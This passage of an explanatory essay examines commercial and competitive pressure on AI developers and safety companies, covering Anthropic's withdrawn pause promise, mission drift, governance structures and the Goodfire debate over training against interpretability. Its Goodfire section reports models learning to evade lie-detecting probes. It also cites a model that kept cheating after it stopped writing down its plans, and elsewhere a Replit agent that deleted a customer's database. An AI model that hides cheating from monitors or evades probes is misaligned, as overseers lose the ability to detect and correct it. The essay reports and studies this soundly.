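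| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months |

Rivals' behaviour had already become more important in earlier versions of the policy. Williams and Freund trace the change from 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version, in 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026, it has promised to hold back only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too.

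The new policy therefore does not cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic is roughly level with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

Competition was one of Anthropic's stated reasons. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. The company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. It argues in the policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

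Anthropic also gave reasons for the change that had less to do with its rivals. It found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it doubted that any company could protect its models from the most capable government hackers without help. Williams and Freund report another argument: under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. This is a serious flaw in any promise to pause, because the people measuring the danger work for the company that would lose money if they found it.

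Anthropic has not lowered the protections it already uses, according to Williams and Freund. But in May 2025 it narrowed one of them, a standard it first applied that month, to exclude theft by employees with sophisticated access to model weights. Anthropic explained that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risks the standard addressed. That may be right, but the explanation is harder to believe because Anthropic arrived at it just before the requirement took effect.

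Critics mostly objected that people had relied on Anthropic's old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka and Mowshowitz argue that Anthropic benefited from the promise and should lose some trust for breaking it, not that it should have kept an unworkable policy.

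Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not promising that they would never move. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but now also defend it. They think it was better for Anthropic to explain its limits than to keep a commitment it was unlikely to honour. However, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

### When a customer wants fewer limits

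Customers can push a developer to weaken its safeguards as well as to strengthen them. A safeguard that blocks bomb-making instructions will sometimes also block a chemistry teacher's legitimate questions. To limit such disruption, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for choosing, among equally safe temporary safeguards, the one that changed customers' experience least. The pressure is harder to accommodate when a customer wants exactly what the safeguard prevents.

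In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, describes the refusal as covering certain offensive operations. The Pentagon responded to the refusal by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

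OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said the agreement included similar limits, though critics considered the wording looser. A customer loses little by rejecting one developer's conditions if another is ready to take the contract.

Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 4 per cent of its 2025 revenue even if all the money had come in one year. The label put much more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the Pentagon might also stop using Claude. Anthropic's filing to go public lists other possible consequences of its political positions, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and visa decisions that affect its staff. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial harm to keep a limit. But the limits concerned how a customer could use Claude, and keeping them didn't require Anthropic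 to delay a model.

### Spending commitments

Developers rent much of their computing power years in advance, so their costs don't fall when sales do. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers since late 2025, according to Yeni Şafak, and contracts that it can cancel or has only planned could nearly double the total. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one arrangement with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, so this arrangement alone would use more than half of that.

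According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. For example, a developer with $5.6 billion in monthly revenue and $5 billion in fixed costs earns $600 million a month. If delaying a model cuts its revenue by 15 per cent, it loses $240 million a month instead.

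But Anthropic could afford a delay. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. That would pay the SpaceX bill for about three and a half years. Its commitments would make a pause of several years very dangerous, but they don't explain why it would skip a six-week test.

Investors' expectations may be a stronger pressure. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's estimated value dropped from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as its growth slowed and AI prices fell. Founders and employees with shares would notice a drop of that size, even if the company had plenty of cash.

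Anthropic told potential investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Companies list every imaginable risk in filings for investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that either problem has occurred. The Wharton professor David Hsu said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

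### A developer with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid these pressures by planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Its founders, Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, promised that its safety work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Investors gave the company $1 billion within months. By October 2026 it had reportedly raised $8 billion in total, still less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Sutskever argues that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because other developers use much of their computing power to serve customers.

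Competition affected the company anyway. In 2025, Meta tried to buy it. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to join Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw advantages in staying out of the daily competition for customers. But he said the company might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI in use.

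The second reason is a good safety argument against the original plan. Millions of users find failures that a small team would miss, and outside evaluators can't test a model without access to it. The plan also postpones commercial pressure more than it removes it. The company's investors will eventually want a return, and until then it has to keep persuading them that it isn't falling behind.

### Influence from the frontier

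Anthropic defends competing at the frontier partly by arguing that it can influence its rivals. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the company's view that leading on safety requires building advanced models, not just writing papers. If Anthropic shows that a safeguard is practical, competitors may copy it, and legislators may later require it.

There is some evidence that safety practices spread between competing developers. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also says that some developers have adopted filters like its own to guard against biological weapons.

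Anthropic's example was only one of several influences on other developers' decisions to write safety frameworks. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 policy that the idea came from METR, which doesn't build models. Governments also pressed developers to write frameworks, and many companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Still, METR might have struggled to persuade OpenAI without a competitor to point to.

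Developers' influence on each other can also weaken safety. Anthropic broadened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced its own clause about rivals six months later. A company that wants to relax a promise can point to a respected competitor that has already done so, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding Anthropic's new risk reports.

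Anthropic has given up some of its restraint as it has become more successful. Mowshowitz recalls that many people, including himself, believed the company would avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. It may never have formally promised this, but its models later became some of the most capable in the world. Anthropic did formally promise to pause, but it withdrew that promise before it had to stop training a model.

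The practices that spread most clearly placed little burden on developers. Writing a framework doesn't delay a product for long, and Anthropic says its filters and related safeguards came at a "reasonable" cost. A developer can persuade its rivals to adopt such measures by showing that they work. Persuading them to accept a six-month delay is much harder, because the delay hurts their business even if it works.

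Anyone defending Anthropic's role also has to count the harm from adding another strong competitor, since in the basic race model more teams usually mean less safety. Nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic has made some inexpensive precautions more common, but there is little sign that it has slowed its rivals.

### Calls for a common slowdown

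In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They addressed the government because each company was unlikely to slow down alone.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Yet Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* points out that Anthropic continued to develop more capable models and released Claude Opus 5.5 that autumn.

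Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers, and that let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A developer wouldn't want to be the first to adopt the proposed 75-day wait. If it produces a much stronger model every four months, waiting 75 days each time would cut its output from three such models a year to just under two. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best commercial ones. A leading developer that waited twice while everyone else continued would lose five months, and customers could then get a better model for free. If all the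 leading developers waited, they would keep their relative positions, but developers outside the agreement could still catch up.

Anthropic has a particularly strong reason not to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. According to the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded assessors on its own but wants the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

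Developers also tend to trust themselves more than their competitors. If Anthropic's managers believe that Claude is safer than the alternatives, they can conclude that slowing down would make the world more dangerous, and OpenAI's managers can reason the same way about their own models. They can't all be right, but each has a sincere reason to continue. A private agreement among developers to slow down would be hard to verify and might break competition law, which is another reason to ask governments for rules.

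David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable because a developer with billions in revenue can pay for assessors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a rule that slowed everyone might help today's leaders stay ahead.

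A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make the public safer, so its details matter more than Amodei's motives. A waiting period that applied only to the few developers with the most powerful models would mainly restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals. A licence that every small developer had to buy before training a model would fit Sacks's description much better. Williams and Freund made the opposite criticism of Anthropic in March, arguing that if competition prevents it from acting alone, it should campaign harder for strong regulation. Amodei's plan partly answers that criticism.

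Developers could do more without waiting for a law. Anthropic already promises to match its rivals' overall protection, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that all the rivals with the most capable models are controlling the catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google could make the same conditional promise, and assessors working inside each company could supply the evidence. None of the three would have to slow down first, but all would have to let outsiders check whether they had kept their promises.

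## How safety companies drift from their purpose, and the structures meant to stop it

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move from its founding purpose towards whatever brings in revenue or funding. Anthropic announced and explained its decision to withdraw its promise to pause, but a smaller safety company can change just as much without announcing anything, by accepting one reasonable piece of work after another.

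### One reasonable step at a time

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, describes three ways a company can drift in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026).

Developers who buy a company's safety tests may also want capability tests and training environments, and may pay more for them. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, which is used to reinforce whatever worked. It is technically very similar to a test. To check whether a coding agent secretly sabotages software, an evaluator needs a realistic codebase, a task and a program that grades the result. If the evaluator removes the check for sabotage and uses the grade as a reward, it has an environment for training better coding agents. The data supplier Scale AI already sells both tests and environments. Its *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* lists training environments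 alongside tests of a model's hacking ability, and describes one set of programming tasks as "ready for training and evaluation".

A company that monitors agents for dangerous behaviour can drift in a similar way. Its records show when an agent tried to get around a restriction and when it got stuck on a spreadsheet. Developers may pay more for the information about spreadsheets, because it helps them build a more capable model.

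A company can also run out of frontier developers to sell to. It then looks for customers among ordinary businesses, and a team that set out to detect models deceiving their developers may end up stopping a shop's chatbot from quoting the wrong price.

Each step away from a safety company's purpose can look like a way to pay for more safety work. Suppose an evaluator has a staff of ten, all safety researchers. It wins a contract for capability tests, hires ten people to run them, and spends the profit on two more safety researchers. The next year it wins a much larger contract for training environments, hires 40 people, and adds three more safety researchers. Its safety team has grown by half, so the managers can truthfully say that both contracts helped. But only 15 of its 65 staff now work on safety, and the other 50 may be speeding up AI by more than the five extra safety researchers can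 offset. If the larger customer threatens to leave over a late delivery, the company will probably take safety researchers off their own projects until the order is finished.

Hobbhahn worries about making this mistake himself. He writes that somebody can argue that almost any decision that trades safety for profit will be better for safety in the long run. For example, training environments might help a company grow and so increase its safety budget, and monitoring ordinary failures might teach it to monitor dangerous ones. He thinks such arguments are sometimes true but very hard to tell apart from excuses.

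One reader of the essay thought safety founders worry too much about drift. The reader pointed out that successful start-ups often change direction, so a founder could build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. This could work, but by then the company would have investors who had funded the first product and staff who had joined to build it. A founder who intends to return could set a date and a budget in advance. For example, a company that had promised to spend 30 per cent of its revenue from training environments on safety research would find it hard to explain spending 5 per cent.

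### Goodfire and training on a model's internals

Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and now also wants to use its findings to train them. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls this "intentional design" in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

Normal training adjusts a model's numbers a little after each example, and the model learns everything the example contains. McGrath describes a text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split each adjustment into parts and label them, for instance as mathematics, pirate speech or encouraging language. Goodfire wants to keep the mathematics and discard the rest. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but McGrath says other methods work. He suggests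 that a language model given written principles could eventually review every example and select what the model in training should learn from it.

This work has commercial appeal because a customer that learns why its model misbehaves still has to fix it. Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company's contracts start at seven figures. When Goodfire raised $150 million in February, it presented model design and scientific discovery as the two areas in which it had proved its approach, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).

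Many safety researchers were alarmed. Satya Benson's *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) asks whether the company is using "the most forbidden technique", the field's name for training a model against the tool meant to reveal its faults. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of a model's lies, and training penalises the model each time the detector goes off. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by telling only the kind of lie that the detector misses. Either way the detector stops going off, and its owner can't tell which has happened. Similarly, when OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, the model stopped writing them down but kept cheating.

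This would be especially harmful if developers relied on interpretability as a final check before release, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed, because the model would already have been trained on the test.

Goodfire's main evidence that it can avoid the problem comes from Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to flag claims the model had probably made up. They then rewarded the model for correcting those claims. The probe read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't evade it by changing its own internals. It would have had to word made-up claims so that the probe missed them, and in this experiment it was apparently easier for the model to learn to stop making things up.

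McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model. The team checked the results using a Google Gemini model that looked up facts on the web. Scores on standard tests barely changed, and the model did not resort to answering "I don't know". When the researchers trained the model for too long, it became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe.

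That is good evidence about false claims, which someone can look up, but much weaker evidence about deception, because a web search can't show whether a model is hiding its intentions. McGrath and Balsam also acknowledge that the research organisation FAR AI tested several designs and found that some taught models to evade the probe.

Goodfire's second answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to be fast because they run constantly, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. How well this works depends on whether the tools have the same weaknesses. Suppose training has removed every lie that the training tool can detect. A testing tool with unrelated weaknesses might catch 90 per cent of the remaining lies, but one with the same weaknesses would catch none. McGrath admits that most current tools share some basic assumptions about how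 models represent ideas.

Readers of Benson's post disagreed about whether any of this is enough. One argued that choosing which parts of an adjustment to keep helps only if Goodfire understands all of them, because otherwise unwanted behaviour will move into the ones it doesn't. Another thought the general idea could be made to work, since people feel rewarded when they believe a distant friend is happy, and this compassion usually lasts a lifetime. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He isn't sure that developers should ever use such methods on frontier models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He also pointed out that he and other safety researchers had worked on the same problem without attracting this criticism.

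Goodfire's leaders agreed with the critics about frontier models. On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said nobody should use the technique on a frontier training run yet, and Balsam advised against using it to make a model less deceptive. Balsam added that Goodfire sells guardrails that depend on reading a model's internals, so making models unreadable would damage its own product.

The limits that McGrath and Balsam set matter for Goodfire's work inside OpenAI, which IT之家 describes as model forensics, a search for risks that ordinary monitoring might miss. A model might learn to evade the tools if it is rewarded based on their readings, but not if they are only used to monitor training. Outsiders would struggle to check that Goodfire stays within those limits. McGrath says it withholds some of its methods because they might be dangerous and some for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't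 tell which reason applies to a given method.

Whether Goodfire has drifted depends on its original purpose. When it raised its first $7 million in August 2024, it already said it helped developers "understand, edit, and debug AI models" and aimed to reduce catastrophic risks, so changing models was part of the plan from the start. Abandoning the limits it set in February because a developer offered to pay it to do so would be a clearer sign of drift.

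### Mechanize and the researchers who left Epoch AI

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Mechanize sells frontier developers training environments, the product that Hobbhahn fears safety companies will drift towards.

The environments imitate an office, with email, chat, web browsers and code editors, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. A model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug. Software grades the work, and the developer uses the grades to train the model. Besiroglu compared the job to making "a very boring video game". Mechanize is starting with software engineering but ultimately wants to make it possible to automate all valuable work. When it launched, it described its potential market as the $60 trillion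 that the world's workers earn each year. Its investors include Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded by calling Besiroglu a traitor. She objected that faster automation is the opposite of keeping people safe from powerful AI. Others felt misled because Epoch had received grants from people who wanted to reduce the risks of AI, and they suspected that its research would now help to speed AI up. They also began to question Epoch's independence.

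The choice of software engineering made matters worse, because AI that can write software may help build more powerful AI. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash called the choice even more irresponsible than the original plan. Someone who seems to be one of the founders replied that a runaway cycle of AI improving itself is unlikely, and that programming mattered mainly because programmers earn a large share of office wages. But in *Machine Learning Engineer*, a job advert that survives as a copy on a recruitment site, Mechanize sought people to help automate machine-learning engineering, with a focus on accelerating AI progress. If the copy is accurate, the advert is hard to reconcile with that reply.

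The accusation of betrayal is weaker than the objection to the work. Besiroglu and his co-founders had argued publicly for some time that the danger from AI was exaggerated, and they believe automation will make people much richer. There is no public evidence that they took anything from Epoch except skills and a reputation. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at the non-profit but said he too had become more sceptical about the risks. Some donors had apparently assumed that an organisation whose work was useful to safety researchers must share their beliefs.

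Mechanize does what its founders said it would do, so it has not drifted. The problem for funders is instead that grants also pay for expertise that people can take elsewhere. Epoch's legal structure could not have prevented this, and a safety company's charter can't stop its researchers from leaving to sell training environments either.

### How common drift is

Nobody has counted how many safety companies have drifted, and people in the field disagree about which ones did good in the first place. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a discussion that began soon after the Mechanize announcement, one commenter claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, but later limited this to companies that build general frontier models. Others named Goodfire and Gray Swan as companies that had helped.

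A fair count would require comparing each company's original purpose with how it now uses its staff and money, and few companies publish that information. Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. Apollo, for example, started selling agent monitoring to ordinary businesses in 2026, which resembles the third of Hobbhahn's paths, but in October it also decided to focus its testing on work inside frontier developers.

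The examples people remember are also a biased sample, because a company that turns down a lucrative contract for training environments rarely announces it, while one that accepts may become well known.

Non-profits drift too, but towards their funders' preferences. If a large grantmaker renews grants for research on deception and declines proposals to campaign against AI companies, researchers will learn to propose work on deception. Some critics accuse Coefficient Giving of this preference, and point out that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of its grants, has also invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving may consider the campaigns less effective, but an organisation that depends on its grants has the same reason to adapt either way.

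Developers can also be funders. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's funding only after the company had used the benchmark to promote a new model. Epoch later said that it should have been more open with them.

Even support for new safety organisations can push them towards becoming for-profit companies. Luthien, which develops tools for controlling coding agents, became a PBC in early 2026 partly because the accelerator Seldon Lab accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also found grants too slow, and was still waiting for the American tax authorities to approve its charitable status.

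### What a public benefit corporation must do

Founders have tried several protections against drift. They differ in what they let somebody block and in how easily somebody else can remove them.

| Protection | What it makes possible | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| PBC status in Delaware | Directors can give up some profit for the public purpose | Vote of the board and a majority of shares |
| Apollo's mission director | One vote out of three on the board | Not announced |
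| Anthropic's trust | Electing a majority of the board | Amendment |
| Anthropic founders' special share | Deciding most other shareholder votes | Fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | Replacing directors and halting a release | Change to the company's charter, with notice to Delaware's attorney general |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Luthien all registered their public benefit corporations (PBCs) in Delaware. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to weigh profit, the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its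 shareholders.

Shareholders are also the only people who can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Goodfire's February valuation, 2 per cent was worth $25 million. At Anthropic's estimated value of $1.5 trillion, it would be $30 billion, but $2 million would be enough once the company is listed. Someone injured by an unsafe model can't sue under this rule. Few investors would want to sue to make their own company less profitable, although a charity could buy shares so that it could sue.

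PBC status is more useful as legal protection for directors who already want to preserve the mission. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control for cash generally have to seek the best price, but a PBC's directors can choose a lower bid from a more careful buyer. The status matters less when directors don't want to sell at all. Goodfire is a PBC, but an ordinary company could also have stayed independent after the talks that The Information reported.

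Some founders doubt that PBC status is worth having. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay argued that any chief executive can justify a costly decision as good for the company in the long term, as the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's often did, and that founders can protect themselves by choosing their directors carefully. The reader also thought that PBC status makes a company slightly less attractive to investors. Ben & Jerry's is a mixed example, though, because good intentions and a special board were not enough after the company changed owners. Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board to protect its social mission, but the board later sued Unilever, accusing it of silencing the company on political issues.

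Investors don't seem to mind much when a safety company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Someone at Fulcrum Research, a safety start-up, said no investor had objected to its PBC status when it first raised money, and believed the same was true of Theorem Labs. Those are only two early-stage companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI have raised far larger sums as PBCs. Investors may be relaxed because the status requires so little of them.

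### Apollo's mission directors

Apollo Research (2026) added further protections when it left its non-profit sponsor and became a PBC in January. It reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project.

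Apollo's board has three seats, so the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo. On a six-seat board, the two mission directors would need one ally to block a proposal, because a tie would defeat it. Apollo's announcement gives them no veto and does not specify who can replace them. Still, a mission director would learn of a plan to sell training environments before it went ahead, and could make the others defend it. Resigning in protest would also embarrass Apollo, because its customers and donors care about its independence.

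Apollo chose its investors with its mission in mind. The venture firm 50Y led the first round, and several other backers already specialised in AI safety. Apollo says more investors wanted to take part than it had room for. But early investors who support the mission offer limited protection, because a company that grows quickly usually needs money later from investors who care more about returns.

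The conversion also raised a question of fairness to donors, who had paid for research that private shareholders would now profit from. Apollo therefore hired a specialist firm to value the intellectual property and bought it from the non-profit at that price. The non-profit must use the money for its mission, for example to support research on how models deceive people. Selling the research is much better than giving it away, but nobody can value early research accurately. If the firm values it at $2 million and it later supports a company worth $500 million, the donors' cause still receives only $2 million. Apollo had at least been telling its funders since 2023 that it might convert.

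Luthien followed a similar plan with weaker protection. Its charter allows an outside body to elect a director who guards the mission, but the founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline. Their shares carry seven votes each. If everyone else's carry one, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the shares. Voting control protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, who would decide whether to take the tempting contract.

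### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between outsiders and its founders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own shares in the company. The seven co-founders own a single special share through a holding company, and it carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The founders keep this vote even if they give away their ordinary shares, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

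Public shareholders will therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic hurry. A fund that owned 10 per cent of the company and demanded the early release of a model could not replace the board or outvote the founders. It could still sell its shares, and a fall in the share price would hurt employees and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

The trust exists for cases where the founders themselves want to go too fast. It has no direct veto over a model, so the trustees would have to replace directors, and the new board would then have to overrule or dismiss the managers. That could take weeks, which is too slow to stop an imminent release but fast enough to change how the company prepares the next one. The trustees also depend on managers, staff and outside assessors to tell them when something is wrong.

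Fortune reports that the trust's power does not expire but that amendments can change it. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts in the vote, shareholders could not reach that majority without the founders. The founders, whom the trust might need to restrain, would then also be its main protection against other shareholders.

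The trust has elected directors to Anthropic's board, but there is no public example of it overruling the company's managers. In February 2026, it did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, though the trustees may well have agreed with the decision.

### When OpenAI's structure changed a decision

The two clearest cases of a structure affecting what a developer did are both from OpenAI. The first came in November 2023, when the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, which discusses an investigation by The New Yorker, recounts that Ilya Sutskever, then a director, had collected about 70 pages of internal messages to make the case against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

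Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and the board took him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but standing by the decision would have left the company with almost no staff. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want the old management back. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they acted against its founders.

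In the second case, public officials helped the non-profit to keep its power. OpenAI had planned to turn its business into a PBC that the non-profit would no longer control. In April 2025, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* summarises their case. The non-profit's directors had a legal duty to put its charitable purpose first, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty on the public's behalf. A PBC's directors would only have to balance that purpose against profit. The letter also warned that investors might escape the cap on their returns, under which any excess went to the non-profit.

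In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead that October on different terms. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new PBC and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The restructuring kept the non-profit control that the letter had called for, but investors got the cap on their returns removed despite the letter's objections.

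These terms go well beyond ordinary PBC law. OpenAI accepted them because an attorney general could have challenged its original plan in court. A start-up that begins as a PBC has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, so nobody has the same power over it.

The Foundation's independence is less certain than its legal rights. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. Delaware's attorney general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, one of whom must be the head of the safety committee. A majority of the Foundation's directors can still be people who approved the company's plans as members of its board.

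## Whether selling safety lowers the risk from AI

Even if a good charter can keep a safety company to its original mission, that mission may not be useful. Supporters of safety businesses believe that some products protect customers today and will also help protect everyone from much more capable AI. Critics think few products do both, or that the products do harm by making AI easier to sell.

### The case for safety as a business

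In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo gives the fullest argument for products that both make a profit and reduce the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by running a project that would take an expert six months. He is less sure that the argument holds for superintelligence.

He argues first that in some fields customers now want roughly what safety researchers want. Until late 2024, models that schemed or knowingly cheated were mostly a theoretical worry. Researchers have since found mild versions of this behavior in real models, and ordinary users have encountered a few, such as when an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's database. A business that pays to prevent such incidents also funds better ways to monitor agents.

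Hobbhahn's second argument is that if AI does a growing share of the world's work, the people in charge of it will need tools to check it, and large companies will probably supply them. Private companies and governments have shaped most fields more than non-profits have, so he wants the leading suppliers to be people who care about extreme risks.

Automated safety research also needs money. Hobbhahn expected an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for it in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture capitalists usually move faster than donors.

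The fourth argument is that safety shouldn't be left to people who only want profits, even if it is profitable. Hobbhahn thinks they would arrive too late, because few customers ask for protection against a failure that hasn't happened yet, and the people who understand such failures mostly work at non-profits or frontier developers. A founder at Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents, is less worried and expects people to pay for solutions once the problems start to hurt them. Waiting works for invented refunds, because the first victims can complain and buy something better, but it doesn't work for a disaster that leaves no second chance.

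Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, in their essay for BlueDot Impact, put more weight on distribution. A research paper helps only if an engineer reads it and acts on it, whereas companies already know how to buy a safety product. They add that governments can more easily require a protection that companies can already buy. Most AI also runs outside the companies that develop it, in places that a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic never sees. A successful company leaves its founders and early staff with money and influence to put into more safety work, though this is equally true of a company that has drifted from its safety goals.

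Investors tend to make a simpler argument. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, written from inside the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, proposes to "make safety profitable" so that caring about it no longer looks like opposing innovation. That might win safety more political support, but a safety product can be profitable without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

### What has to carry over

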